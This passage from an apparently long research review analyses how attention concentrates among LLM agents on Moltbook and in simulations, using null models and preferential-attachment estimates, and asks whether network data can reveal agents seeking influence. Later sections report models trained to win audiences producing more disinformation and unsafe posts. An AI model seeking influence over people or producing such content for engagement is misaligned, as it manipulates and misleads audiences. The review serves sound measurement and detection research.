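The researchers compared the predictions with 50 simulated networks for each of two pairs of models. On average, the predicted shares were off by about 10% of the true value for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and by 11% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The mean squared errors were about 10% and 13%, which correspond to root-mean-square errors of 32% and 36%. These are much larger than the average errors, which suggests that a few predictions were far off, perhaps in the first steps, when the shares are small.

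### Which agents became central

Agents using the larger or newer of two models generally became more prominent, though the gap varied with the task. The pairings were GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash with 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Llama 3.3 70B with Llama 3.1 8B. Agents using closed-weight models also generally became more prominent than those using open-weight models, in pairings of GPT with Llama, Gemini with Qwen, and Grok with Mistral.

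Agents' roles also affected how central they became. When every agent used Gemini 3.5 Flash, Explainers became more central than Verifiers, Comprehensive Analysts more central than Selective Analysts, and Proponents in a debate more central than Opponents. The same happened when all agents used a GPT model. The ranking mostly held even when Zhang and Krishnamurthy gave the less prominent role the stronger Gemini model. They call this a glass-ceiling effect because the more capable agents remain less central.

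Labels may explain part of this pattern. The prompts name each agent's model and role, so a listener could have preferred "gpt-4.1" to "gpt-4.1-mini" without judging the arguments. Swapping the labels while keeping the models the same would test this.

The measure of influence is also open to question because it divides a type's outgoing weight by its incoming weight, so a type can raise its score by accepting less incoming weight. If types R and B each supply half of all outgoing weight, but R accepts 40% of the incoming weight and B accepts 60%, R scores 1.25 and B scores 0.83. Stronger models may therefore look more influential partly because they are more selective about which agents they listen to.

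### How errors spread from central agents

The researchers studied the consequences by freezing the finished networks and running five rounds of communication, averaging the results over 50 questions. Both false claims and true evidence reached more of the network when they came from central agents than from agents at the edge. The share of correct answers rose from round to round when reliable agents were central, and false answers became more common when they weren't.

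This is plausible, since central agents are connected to more listeners. But every agent in this test used Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the two kinds of network must have differed in something else, presumably the agents' roles. Those roles, rather than the agents' positions in the network, could have caused some of the extra errors.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy then reduced the weight of ties from the favoured role to the other, for example from Explainers to Verifiers. As the reduction grew, accuracy improved modestly in networks where less reliable agents were central and gradually declined where reliable agents were. The quality of answers in debates changed in the same way.

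One paper concludes that designers should strengthen preferential attachment when it favours capable agents. Its adjustment can only weaken the favoured ties, however, so the evidence for strengthening preferential attachment is indirect. Weakening ties also reduces how much agents communicate, which could by itself explain the decline in accuracy. Removing the same amount of communication at random would show whether it mattered which ties were weakened.

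### Do newer models follow the crowd?

The experiments in which agents saw connection counts used models from 2025 or earlier. If the preference for popular accounts kept growing with newer models, as it did between GPT-3.5 and its successors, connections among agents in 2026 would be even more concentrated. The closest recent evidence comes from choices between items instead of accounts. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents from 13 models chose items on their own or after seeing what earlier agents had chosen. The researchers compared how well later agents' choices could be predicted from the first 30 agents' choices and from an item's appeal to agents choosing alone.

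When earlier choices had a strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the later ranking better than the items' own appeal did for all 13 models. For Gemma 3 4B, a small model, the correlation was 0.998 for the first choices and 0.118 for appeal, so later agents almost exactly reproduced whatever ranking the first ones set. Under weaker influence, where popularity didn't determine an item's place in the list, the first choices were still the better predictor for 12 of the models. The exception was GPT-5, with correlations of 0.823 for the first choices and 0.885 for appeal. People also relied on the first choices only when the influence was strong. One exception among 13 models doesn't establish a trend, but it shows that a recent model doesn't necessarily follow the crowd more closely than older ones.

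*Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) also found a link between posts' popularity counts and agents' engagement on a simulated social media platform. The strength of the link depended on how much content the agents saw and what they knew about other users' behaviour. The counts came from the agents' own activity, so part of the link may exist because some posts would have done well even without a visible count.

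How much agents' choices add to concentration therefore depends largely on what they can see besides popularity counts. When they see little else, they favor popular members strongly enough to create a dominant hub, limited mainly by how many members each newcomer sees. When they also see profiles and shared contacts, popularity has much less effect. The exponents of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 in the friendship networks are low enough that no agent gets extremely far ahead. Agents on Moltbook read posts as well as counts, which suggests a weaker effect there too, but the friendship-network exponents come from models released in 2024 or earlier.

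None of the experiments on ties gave agents false follower counts. An experiment could measure the effect of the number itself by showing some agents a profile with ten followers and others the same profile with 10,000. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran a similar test on people by adding upvotes to randomly chosen comments.

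## Testing an observed network against null models

Researchers who have only a real platform's records have to compare them with simulated networks, called null models, because they can't hide follower counts or shuffle a list to see what changes, as experimenters can. Null models differ in how much they copy from the records, and each can test only what it leaves to chance.

| Null model | Copied from the record | What it can test |
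|---|---|---|
| Random ties | Numbers of agents and ties | Whether the network differs from pure chance |
| Rewiring | Each agent's incoming and outgoing ties, as counts | Who connects to whom, but not concentration |
| Preferential attachment with real arrival times | When agents joined and ties formed, and how much new ties favour popular agents | Whether age and popularity explain concentration |
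| The same, with fitness | Also each agent's own rate of attracting ties | Whether an agent's appeal changed |
| Event model | Also each agent's exposure and activity | Whether an agent attracts more ties than its visibility explains |

### Random ties

The simplest null model keeps the observed numbers of agents and ties but places the ties at random. Researchers generate many such networks, calculate a statistic in each, and count how often it reaches the observed value. In Price and colleagues' comment network, accounts have an average of about eight commenters. If the ties were placed at random, the most popular author would have roughly 21 commenters, but eudaemon_0 had 423.

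Some comparisons with a null model need no simulation. In the reply network that Holtz studied, 0.2% of all possible ties exist, so about 0.2% of ties would be mutual by chance, compared with the 19.7% observed. Clustering measures how often two agents connected to a third are also connected to each other. Ignoring direction, 0.35% of pairs are connected, so chance would give a clustering of 0.35%, compared with the 4.3% that Holtz found.

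Rejecting a model that places links at random shows little, because differences in how much agents write are enough to reject it. One account in Price and colleagues' network commented on posts by 3,473 different authors, which random placement would almost never produce.

### Rewiring that keeps every agent's degree

Rewiring allows for these differences. The program picks two ties, A→B and C→D, and swaps their ends to make A→D and C→B. It skips any swap that would connect an agent to itself or duplicate a tie. After many swaps the connections are scrambled, but every agent still has as many incoming and outgoing ties as before. Researchers repeat this to get many rewired networks and express the difference as a z-score:

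z = (real value − average of the rewired networks) / their standard deviation

A large z-score for clustering means that the agents' numbers of ties don't explain how tightly they group together.

Rewiring cannot test concentration because it never changes in-degrees. The Gini coefficient of in-degree, the top-10 share and the effective number of leaders depend only on in-degrees, so they are identical in every rewired network and their z-scores are undefined (zero divided by zero). The first five-agent example, in which B, C, D and E follow A, A follows B, and B follows C, cannot be rewired at all, because every possible swap would duplicate a tie or make an agent follow itself.

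In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) rewired a network of 17,417 agents and 161,320 ties collected on 2 February. Each tie ran from a commenter to the author of the post or comment being answered. The real network had much higher clustering than the rewired ones and divided more cleanly into communities, and its well-connected agents were more often tied to poorly connected ones. The share of agents in the largest connected group was about the same in both, so the agents' numbers of ties are enough to explain it.

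The higher clustering could come from agents posting in the same submolt, accounts sharing an operator, or timing. Real agents mostly meet others that are active at the same time, which makes their contacts more likely to know each other. Rewiring, however, can connect an account that stopped posting on 29 January to one that joined on 2 February. Swapping only ties from the same day and submolt would show how much clustering remains after controlling for timing and submolt.

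Hou and Ji also describe attention on Moltbook as extremely unequal, since the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming ties. Their rewired networks can't show whether this is unusual, but a power law with an exponent of 2.5, which ordinary preferential attachment can produce, would give the top 10% about 46% of incoming ties.

### Why Hou and Ji's triads conflict with their clustering

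Hou and Ji then sorted groups of three agents, called triads, by the ties among them. Empty triads, which have no ties, were more common than in the rewired networks. Nearly all types with at least one tie were rarer, including closed triangles. This is hard to reconcile with high clustering, which means triangles are common relative to the number of connected groups of three.

Hou and Ji calculated clustering on the whole network, but to save computing time they counted triads among only 5,000 randomly chosen agents. Any three agents have the same 2.4% chance of all being in the sample, whether or not they have ties to each other, so on average the proportions of each type of triad match those in the whole network.

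A single sample can still be far from the average, and a count of ties suggests that this one was. In a network of n agents, every tie belongs to n − 2 triads. Rewiring keeps the number of ties, so it also keeps the total number of ties added up over all triads. If the real network has more empty triads than the rewired networks, its other triads must contain the same total between fewer of them, so some type with two or more ties must be more common. A general shortage of connected triads is possible only if the sample had fewer ties than the networks it was compared with.

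Hubs make such a shortage likely. The sample should contain about 13,300 ties on average. An agent with 3,473 outgoing ties, like the busiest commenter in Price and colleagues' data, would add about 1,000 ties to a sample that included it, but it has a 71% chance of being left out. Most samples would therefore miss most hubs and have fewer ties than average, while a few would include several hubs and have many more.

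Hou and Ji don't specify whether they took the same sample from the rewired networks. If they compared one sample with whole rewired networks, or with different samples, missing hubs could make nearly every connected triad look rare. This is the most likely explanation, although a few triad types that aren't rare could also balance the count. Counting triads in the full network, or rewiring the sample itself, would show whether sampling caused the pattern.

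Hou and Ji also don't report how many swaps they made or how many rewired networks they generated. Too few swaps would leave the rewired networks close to the original and hide real differences, so this omission doesn't undermine the finding that clustering was higher.

### Estimating the attachment kernel

Testing for concentration requires a null model that lets in-degree vary. Preferential attachment allows this, but researchers first need to estimate the attachment kernel from time-stamped ties.

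Jeong, Néda and Barabási, in *Measuring preferential attachment for evolving networks*, counted each member's ties at one date and then recorded which members gained ties during a short period afterwards. The period has to be short because an agent with ten ties becomes less likely to get the next one as the whole network grows. Few members have very many ties, so the estimates for them are noisy. To smooth the estimates, the researchers used the running total that De Marzo and colleagues later applied to GPT-3.5's choices. This total grows as k^(γ+1) if the kernel is proportional to k^γ. Jeong, Néda and Barabási found γ of about 0.95 for citations and 1.05 for connections on the Internet, but about 0.8 for scientific co-authors and film actors.

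They also separated newcomers' ties from ties between existing members. Among actors, γ was between 0.7 and 1 for newcomers' ties and close to 1 for ties between existing members. Researchers should make the same distinction on Moltbook, where by October existing agents were writing nearly all the posts.

Newman, in *Clustering and preferential attachment in growing networks*, used the order in which ties formed. His method compares the share of new ties that went to agents with k ties with those agents' share of the population. In this example, 1,000 agents receive 1,000 new ties:

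| Followers before | Agents | New ties received | Relative chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 600 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 150 | 200 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 50 | 200 | 4 |

Agents with ten followers were 5% of the population and got 20% of the ties, so their relative chance is 4. If popularity made no difference, every relative chance would be 1. Here, having ten times as many followers triples the relative chance, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.5. The number of agents in each row changes constantly, so Newman recalculated the population shares before every new tie.

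In six years of physics and biomedical papers, Newman found that a researcher's chance of gaining a new co-author rose almost linearly with their number of past co-authors. The chance fell above about 150 co-authors in physics and 600 in biomedicine, probably because researchers have limited time to collaborate. A similar drop on Moltbook could instead occur because Price and colleagues' crawl collected at most 100 comments per post.

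Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira (2017) write in *PAFit* that Jeong and colleagues' method gives noisy estimates and that Newman's method is exact only for a linear kernel. Their software, also called PAFit, looks for the kernel that makes the recorded ties most likely, without assuming the kernel's shape. It performed better than both older methods in the simulations from their earlier paper (2015).

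Researchers could estimate a kernel from daily follower counts for every Moltbook agent, without knowing who follows whom, because the methods use only each agent's count and its gain. Unfollowing would make the gains less accurate. A single day's counts are much weaker evidence. *Nonparametric estimation of the preferential attachment function from one network snapshot* (2021) adapts PAFit to work with a single snapshot, but in an example without any preference for popularity, the method left in a distortion it was meant to remove.

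Age also affects the estimated exponent. For a citation network, *Estimating the dynamics of kernel-based evolving networks* reports an exponent of 0.85 when the kernel depends only on citations and 1.14 when it also depends on a paper's age. Older papers have more citations but attract fewer new ones, so ignoring age hides part of the effect of popularity. Moltbook accounts age much faster than papers, and most become inactive within hours, so researchers should probably count only accounts that have posted recently.

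The kernel can also change over time. *Identifying time dependence in network growth* (2020) notes that most studies assume it doesn't. On Moltbook, the instructions about following other agents changed on 25 February, so researchers should estimate the kernel separately before and after that date.

### Replaying the network's growth

With a kernel, researchers can simulate the platform's history. The simulation adds each agent and each tie at the time it really appeared, but chooses each tie's recipient at random according to the kernel. Researchers then compare the real top-10 share or the leader's in-degree with the values from, for example, 1,000 simulations. If 12 simulations produce a leader with an in-degree at least as high as the real one's, the p-value is 13/1,001, or about 0.013, because the real network counts as one more simulation.

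Researchers can test individual agents in the same way, by comparing each one with simulated agents that joined on the same day. But a 1% threshold would flag about 100 of 10,000 accounts even if the null model were correct, so researchers should lower the threshold when they test many accounts. A flagged account is a candidate for closer examination.

Rejecting the null model means that arrival time and popularity, as modelled, don't produce as much concentration as the observed network has. The extra concentration might come from better posts, promotion by the platform or fake accounts.

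The model can also pass the test misleadingly if the feed affects the kernel estimate. For example, a feed that shows only popular posts makes the estimated kernel steep, so the replays will reproduce the concentration that the feed caused. A kernel estimated from another platform or an experiment would avoid this problem, but it might not fit Moltbook's agents.

### Separating popularity from fitness

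Differences in fitness can look exactly like preferential attachment. Suppose 1,000 agents join on the same day and nobody considers popularity when choosing whom to follow. Each week, 900 of the agents gain one follower each, and the other 100, whose posts are better, gain ten each. After ten weeks, the two groups have ten and 100 followers per agent. The following week, each agent with 100 followers gains ten times as many as each agent with ten, so Newman's method would estimate a perfectly linear kernel.

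Chance gains in followers can distinguish preferential attachment from fitness. Suppose one of the better agents happens to gain 20 extra followers. Under linear preferential attachment, it should then gain about 12 a week instead of 10, while under fitness alone it should still gain 10. One agent's weekly gains fluctuate too much to reveal this difference, but the combined gains of thousands of agents can.

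In *Joint estimation of preferential attachment and node fitness in growing complex networks* (2016), Pham and colleagues extended PAFit to estimate both effects at once. In their model, the chance that a new tie goes to agent i is

πᵢ = A(kᵢ) ηᵢ / Σⱼ A(kⱼ) ηⱼ

where A is the kernel, kᵢ is the agent's current number of ties and ηᵢ is its fitness. The software finds the values that make the recorded ties most likely, subject to two penalties. One discourages sharp bends in the kernel, and the other keeps fitness values close to 1 unless there is good evidence that they differ. To decide how strong the penalties should be, the software fits the model to the first 75% of ties and checks how well it predicts the rest.

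In two simulated networks with both preferential attachment and fitness effects, ignoring fitness made the error in the estimated kernel about four times as large when the true kernel was linear, and ten times as large when it wasn't. Pham and colleagues then analysed posts on Facebook users' walls from 2007 to 2009. Both effects were present, but fitness mattered more. The kernel also flattened at high counts, so for users who already had very many wall posts, having even more did little to attract new ones.

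A replay with fitness can test whether an agent's appeal changed, but not whether the agent is unusually attractive, because its high fitness is already part of the model. Researchers would estimate fitness from the first few months, simulate the next few, and look for agents that gained ties much faster than predicted. A new language model, new instructions from the operator or a place in the feed could cause such a jump. Researchers would also need enough ties per agent to estimate fitness. Pham and colleagues evaluated fitness estimates only for members that had gained at least five new ties, while the median Moltbook account in Sodano and colleagues' data had comments from six agents in total.

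### Adding exposure and activity

Event models separate an agent's visibility from the rest of its fitness by treating each new tie as an event and asking why it went to this agent instead of another one available at that moment. One simple version multiplies each agent's weight in the formula above by vⱼ, the number of recent views of its posts:

πᵢ = A(kᵢ) ηᵢ vᵢ / Σⱼ A(kⱼ) ηⱼ vⱼ

Suppose two agents have the same number of followers. One posts 30 times in a week, and the other posts three times. Each post gets 200 views. The first agent gains 60 followers and the second gains six. The first would seem to have ten times the fitness if the model left out exposure, but both gained one follower per 100 views, so they have the same fitness once exposure is included. If views are unavailable, researchers can substitute the number of posts multiplied by the number of agents active at the time.

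An agent that still stands out in this model attracts more ties per view than similar agents do. Its posts may be more persuasive or useful, or accounts belonging to its operator may be following it. But an event model can't test what it holds fixed, just as rewiring can't test concentration. If an agent gained its audience by posting every three minutes, it wouldn't stand out, because the model takes its visibility as given. Researchers should therefore report results with and without activity in the model.

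Moltbook's public data can support only a rough version of this test, because the feed snapshots that Mukherjee and colleagues saved are so far apart. They report that 87% of posts with coordinated activity appeared in at least one snapshot. That would be about 4,780 of the 5,479 such posts in their main comparison, but all the snapshots together contain only 3,100 sightings. At least one of these figures must be wrong or refer to a different set of posts.

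The researchers compared posts with and without coordinated activity, matching them by submolt and time, which is a simple alternative to an event model. Coordinated posts received about 6.1 times the early engagement and 3.4 times the exposure of the other posts, but these ratios fell to 4.7 and 2.0 when the researchers left out accounts linked to the platform. They also tried six definitions of coordination, varying the number of agents and the length of the time window. The main results come from the definition that gave the largest differences, although coordinated posts had at least twice the exposure under all six.

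### Why a straight line on a log plot proves little

Many studies skip null models and look only at the shape of the distribution. With logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law with exponent α appears as a straight line with slope −α, so researchers often take a roughly straight line as a sign of preferential attachment.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, fitted lines to histograms of 10,000 artificial values drawn from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, and got exponents between about 1.2 and 1.5. Part of the problem is that most values far out in the tail never occur, and a logarithmic graph leaves out these zeros, so the few large values that do occur make the tail look too thick. Linear preferential attachment always gives an exponent above 2, so an estimate of 1.5 would wrongly rule it out.

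They recommend a formula based on maximum likelihood, which recovered the correct exponent in their tests. For whole-number counts it is approximately

α = 1 + n / Σᵢ ln(xᵢ / (x_min − ½))

where the sum covers the n values that are at least x_min, the point where the power law starts. The formula gives an exponent even if the data don't follow a power law. A second step therefore generates many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and counts how often they fit worse than the real data. If this happens in more than 10% of cases, the power law is plausible. The last step checks whether another distribution, such as a lognormal, fits better.

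Mukherjee and colleagues applied this goodness-of-fit test to three versions of their Moltbook network. The exponents were 1.95, 2.77 and 2.83, and the p-values were 0.00, 0.01 and 0.02, so the test rejects a power law in all three. They therefore describe the network as heavy-tailed and warn against calling it a pure power law. Hou and Ji also estimated exponents by maximum likelihood but reported no goodness-of-fit test, so their exponents don't show that Moltbook follows a power law.

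Rejecting a power law doesn't rule out preferential attachment, since *A Preferential Attachment Paradox* (2017) shows how it can produce a lognormal degree distribution in a growing network. Time-stamped ties are better evidence of whether preferential attachment occurred, but *Preferential Attachment in Online Networks* (2013) notes that most studies have only a single snapshot of the network.

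The shape of the distribution can still point to errors in the data. Price and colleagues plotted the share of agents with more than a given number of upvotes. On logarithmic scales, the slope was −0.97 between 10 and 1,000 upvotes but only −0.36 above 1,000. Linear preferential attachment would give a slope steeper than −1. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* warns that fitting lines to log plots "can be grossly erroneous". However, this kind of plot gave much smaller errors than histograms in Clauset and colleagues' tests, so the flat tail is probably not a fitting error. The reported bug that let agents vote repeatedly could have caused it.

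### The 884-fold gap between early and late agents

Price and colleagues divided the agents that had posted on Moltbook into four equal groups by the date of their first post. Agents in the earliest group had received 1,692 upvotes on average, and those in the later groups 33, 16 and 1.9.

The growth models also predict large gaps. The table compares the gaps between successive quarters with those predicted by random choice and by preferential attachment with two growth exponents (β).

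| | Moltbook | Random choice | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter ÷ second | 51 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 23 |
| Second ÷ third | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Third ÷ last | 8.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| First ÷ last | 884 | 17 | 42 | 252 |

The gap between the second and third quarters is close to every prediction. Most of the excess comes from the first quarter. A growth exponent of 0.97 would produce an overall gap of about 884, but only if newcomers chose almost entirely by existing upvotes. Even then, the model would predict a gap of only 4.1 between the third and last quarters.

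A few accounts explain most of the first quarter's lead. The top 1% (151 accounts) received 97% of all upvotes. The four averages imply a total of about 4.4 million upvotes, so the other accounts received about 133,000. Even if all of those had gone to the first quarter, its agents outside the top 1% would have averaged at most about 56, or about 30 times the last quarter's 1.9. That ratio is within the range of the growth models.

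The medians support the same conclusion. Among the first quarter of agents to arrive, the median agent had 21 upvotes, compared with one in the last quarter, a ratio of 21. For agents in the middle of those two quarters, random choice predicts a ratio of about 16, and preferential attachment predicts about 26 with β = 0.5 and 43 with β = 0.9. The match is rough, because the last quarter's median could easily have been two, which would halve the observed ratio. But the typical early agent's lead is about what random choice predicts, with no voter favouring popular accounts.

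Price and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with preferential attachment but does not prove it, and they give three reasons for caution. First, late arrivals had less time to collect upvotes. The growth models only partly account for this because they assume that agents never leave. On Moltbook, the earliest arrivals stayed active for 85 hours on average and the latest for 0.7 hours, so early agents also had far more time to write posts. Comparing the upvotes on each agent's first post would remove most of this advantage. A post gets nearly all its upvotes within a day, so the comparison would need to exclude only agents that joined on the last day.

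Early accounts may also have had other advantages, such as more skilled operators, promotion by the platform or less competition. Competition grew, since the crawl contains four posts from 28 January and 7,899 from 2 February. Promotion is plausible if the links in Mukherjee and colleagues' data are genuine, because they connect the ten most discussed agents to the X account of Moltbook's creator. Repeating the calculation without the linked accounts would show how much of the gap depends on them.

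Price and colleagues can't tell whether early upvotes attracted more upvotes or whether better agents happened to join early. A model with both popularity and fitness could help separate these explanations, but it requires the time of each upvote, and the crawl has only totals. Comments do have timestamps, so researchers could run the test on new commenters instead, at least for authors whose posts stayed below the limit of 100 comments.

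## What network evidence can say about an agent's intent

Influence-seeking is only one possible reason for an account to have a lead that no null model explains. If an agent gained more influence than the model predicts, a researcher who concludes that it sought influence has to assume four things, any of which can be false: that the null model left out nothing important, that the agent's actions produced the lead, that the agent took those actions in order to gain influence, and that this aim was the agent's own and not its operator's.

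Price and colleagues make no claims about belief or intent because Moltbook's checks on accounts were weak. Ting and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that agents follow "a logic of cumulative utility rather than short term engagement optimization". They base this on the moderate correlation between karma and followers and the weak link between activity and influence.

One line in an operator's instructions could produce a correlation between accounts' karma and their follower counts. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week with the same checklist, which told them to follow any agent whose content they had upvoted several times. Agents following this instruction would follow accounts they had already given karma, whether or not they considered those accounts reliable.

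### Leads that nobody sought

Promotion by the platform is easy to leave out of a null model. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes a karma leaderboard on the site's homepage. Agents use the programming interface and may never see that page, but their operators can see it and might tell them to follow the accounts listed there.

Li found that posts following the suggestions in Moltbook's instruction file drew 4.2 times as much engagement as other posts. An agent could therefore look unusually successful just by doing what the file suggested.

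*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) provides the best evidence that a lead in influence can arise without any difference in goals. The researchers built a small simulated social network and gave each agent the name, biography and sample posts of a real Moltbook account. Five open-weight models took turns running these personas, so any ambition written into a persona moved with it from model to model. Every agent published one post before the simulation began. If agents running on one model had written too large a share of the posts, the software temporarily stopped them from posting.

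Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b received 1.42 times their proportional share of comments. They were the most-commented group in 94% of the 94 runs that included them alongside one or two other models. In runs that compared the same persona under two models, posts averaged 11.5 comments with gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 with Mistral's Magistral-Small. The lead appeared in the first quarter of the runs and then shrank slightly, so it didn't depend on a slow build-up of popularity.

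Differences in how many comments posts received seem to come from the writing. Post length and style were the main predictors of comments per post, and adding which model wrote the post barely improved the prediction. The most distinctive phrases of gpt-oss-20b included "merkle root" and "audit trail", which apparently drew replies from the other models. Even so, length, style, model and persona together predicted only about a quarter of the variation.

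Roytburg and Ippolito found that the share of variation in comments per post explained by the model rose from 10.2% with two models in the network to 31.7% with four, while the share explained by the persona fell from 8.6% to 5.6%. They take this as a sign that the model matters more in more mixed networks. Part of the rise probably comes from which models were present, because the most and least popular models, gpt-oss-20b and Magistral-Small, appeared together in every four-model run but in only one of the ten possible pairs and three of the ten possible trios.

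A null model that treats all accounts as equally appealing would flag agents on gpt-oss-20b as a group. Researchers could reduce this problem by using each account's text to guess which language model it runs on. Roytburg and Ippolito's classifier correctly identified which of five models wrote a text 92% of the time, and 90% of the time when the personas were new to it. Moltbook's agents run on many more models, so accuracy there would be lower.

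### Whose aim it was

Even when an agent's own actions produced the lead, the agent may not have taken them for that purpose. An agent that answers questions about a piece of software will gain followers if its answers are good. If the answers stopped bringing followers, an agent seeking influence would try something else, while one with another purpose would keep answering. Platform records don't reveal this difference because they cover only the period when the followers kept coming.

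The operator's role is just as hard to see. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that the files in which an owner sets an agent's personality and rules stay on the owner's machine and can't be read from Moltbook. Posting times are only a weak sign of human steering.

Wilson and colleagues wrote the personality files for four agents themselves and varied nothing else, so they could measure how much the files matter. All four agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent designed as a reserved oracle averaged 9 words per post or comment, while the one designed as an explainer averaged 261. If longer posts draw more comments on Moltbook, as they did in Roytburg and Ippolito's simulation, an operator could raise an agent's influence through its personality file without mentioning followers in it.

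The study also included agents on four other models, whose averages ranged from 96 words for GPT 5.4 to 216 for Claude Opus 4.7. These are harder to compare with the default agent on Gemini, because it was prompted to engage according to its personality file and the other four were prompted only to engage with the platform. Each setting had just one agent, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The study measured writing and choice of topics, not followers or karma, so it can't show which settings made an agent influential.

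### How many flagged accounts would be seekers

Price and colleagues' crawl contains 15,083 accounts. If a researcher tests each one against a correct null model with a 1% false-alarm rate, the test will flag about 151 accounts even if none of them seeks influence.

Now suppose that 15 accounts do seek it, and that the test catches 80% of them. It flags 12 seekers and about 151 others, so only 7% of the flagged accounts are seekers. In general, with N accounts, s seekers, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f,

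share of flagged accounts that are seekers = sd / (sd + (N − s)f)

| Seekers | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Seekers flagged | Others flagged | Seekers among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 80% | 1% | 12 | 151 | 7% |
| 15 | 80% | 0.1% | 12 | 15 | 44% |
| 15 | 80% | 5% | 12 | 753 | 2% |
| 15 | 17% | 1% | 2.5 | 151 | 2% |
| 1,500 | 80% | 1% | 1,200 | 136 | 90% |

The 5% row is probably closer to real conditions than the 1% rows, because the 1% covers only agents that exceed the null model by chance. An agent can also exceed it without seeking influence if it is useful, promoted or stylistically appealing. The 17% row shows what happens if only three of the 15 seekers attract extra followers. The test flags each of the other 12 with a probability of 1%, the same as for any ordinary account.

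The last row shows how much the accuracy of the flags depends on the number of seekers, which nobody knows. If a tenth of the accounts on a platform were trying to gain influence, most flags would be right.

A stricter threshold helps, but it takes more computing time and usually misses more seekers. To flag an account at the 0.1% level, a researcher needs at least 999 simulated histories of the platform, and with exactly 999, the account's score must exceed its score in every one. Adding a second test with the same error rates would be more effective. If its errors were independent of the first test's, both tests would flag about ten seekers and one or two other accounts, so 86% of the accounts flagged by both would be seekers.

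However, two network scores are not two independent tests. PageRank and in-degree were closely correlated in the same crawl, so an account that ranked high on one by accident would often rank high on the other. The second test has to use different evidence, such as what the agent wrote or what its operator told it to do.

### Studying only the agents that rose

Many explanations of influence start with the top-ranked accounts. Selecting on the outcome makes any trait those accounts share look like the reason for their success. If 90% of all accounts ask others to follow them back, and asking has no effect, about 90 of the top 100 will have asked. A researcher who reads only those 100 may conclude that asking works. Reading 100 accounts with few followers would show that about 90 of them had asked too.

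Ranking agents by results hides those that seek influence and fail. AI Digest publishes a history of AI Village, a group of agents that pursue set goals in public. In November 2025 the goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game. Over 11 days the agents sent more than 120 marketing emails but spent most of their time on bugs in publishing the game and logging in. Earlier that year they competed to run the most profitable merchandise store. Claude Opus 4 won with a profit of $126, and a Gemini model never managed to list a product. A ranking of results would identify only the winner, although all the agents had the same goal. A language model wrote these summaries, and the site warns that they may contain errors.

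Choosing agents at their peak also distorts comparisons over time. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), researchers used bot accounts to give awards to people on Reddit and counted their contributions over the next 120 hours. Because the researchers had chosen people during bursts of activity, contributions fell afterwards even in the control group. Without that group, the awards would have appeared to discourage people. Similarly, if a researcher picked this month's fastest-growing agents and had their operators remove an instruction about followers, growth would probably slow whether or not the instruction had mattered. Removing it from a random half of the agents would show whether it had.

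### Agents told or trained to win an audience

Researchers can measure a network test's detection and false-alarm rates by adding accounts whose instructions they know. The positive controls would be agents told to gain as many followers as possible. The negative controls would be otherwise identical agents told to do a job, such as answering questions about software, with no mention of followers. The detection rate is the share of positive controls that the test flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative controls that it flags.

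Researchers would need many negative controls. If none of 50 is flagged, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%, and ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 agents with none flagged. The negative controls also may not be indifferent to followers, because a model's training may have left it with a habit of seeking approval. Researchers would need to read what both groups did, if only to check that the positive controls tried to gain influence.

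No published experiment appears to have run this comparison on a platform and reported the followers each group gained. *Learning to Make Friends* (2025) comes close by giving agents in a simulated network reward-based tasks, but it studies how social ties form. *IO Factory* (2026) simulates organised influence campaigns and includes feed exposure and a comparison with an active baseline in each study's record, both of which such an experiment would need.

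The closest quantitative experiment is in *Moloch's Bargain*, where El and Zou (2025) trained models to win an audience and compared them with the same models before training. In the social media task, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote posts about news articles. GPT-4o mini played twenty readers with different personas, who chose between competing posts. One training method fine-tuned the model on the posts that most readers preferred. The other also taught the model to predict the readers' comments.

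With the second method, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model 57.5% of the time, and Llama's did so 52.4% of the time. In a separate sales task, people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, a gain of about the same size. Optimising for an audience therefore had a real but small effect. A researcher would need about 350 comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 57.5% from an even split at the usual 5% level, but the median Moltbook account in Sodano and colleagues' data had received only eight comments.

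A win rate of 57.5% is 1.15 times an even share. In Roytburg and Ippolito's simulation, agents on gpt-oss-20b received 1.42 times their share of comments, though they weren't trained to attract them. The comparison is rough because the tasks and audiences differ, but it suggests that we can't tell from the size of a lead whether an agent was built to win an audience or has a style that happens to appeal to one.

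The training also had no consistent effect on content. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly more common for both. El and Zou found that training for success increased harmful content in nine of their ten comparisons. Llama's disinformation was the exception, so a researcher who looked for false claims as a sign of influence-seeking would have missed it in Llama.

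It's also debatable whether these models seek influence. Training rewarded whatever readers had liked, so the models may have learned to write persuasively without having influence as a goal. El and Zou could test this by changing the audience's tastes after training and showing the models the results. The models should adapt if they seek influence, and keep writing in the old style if persuasion is only a habit.

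### Randomising what agents have and see

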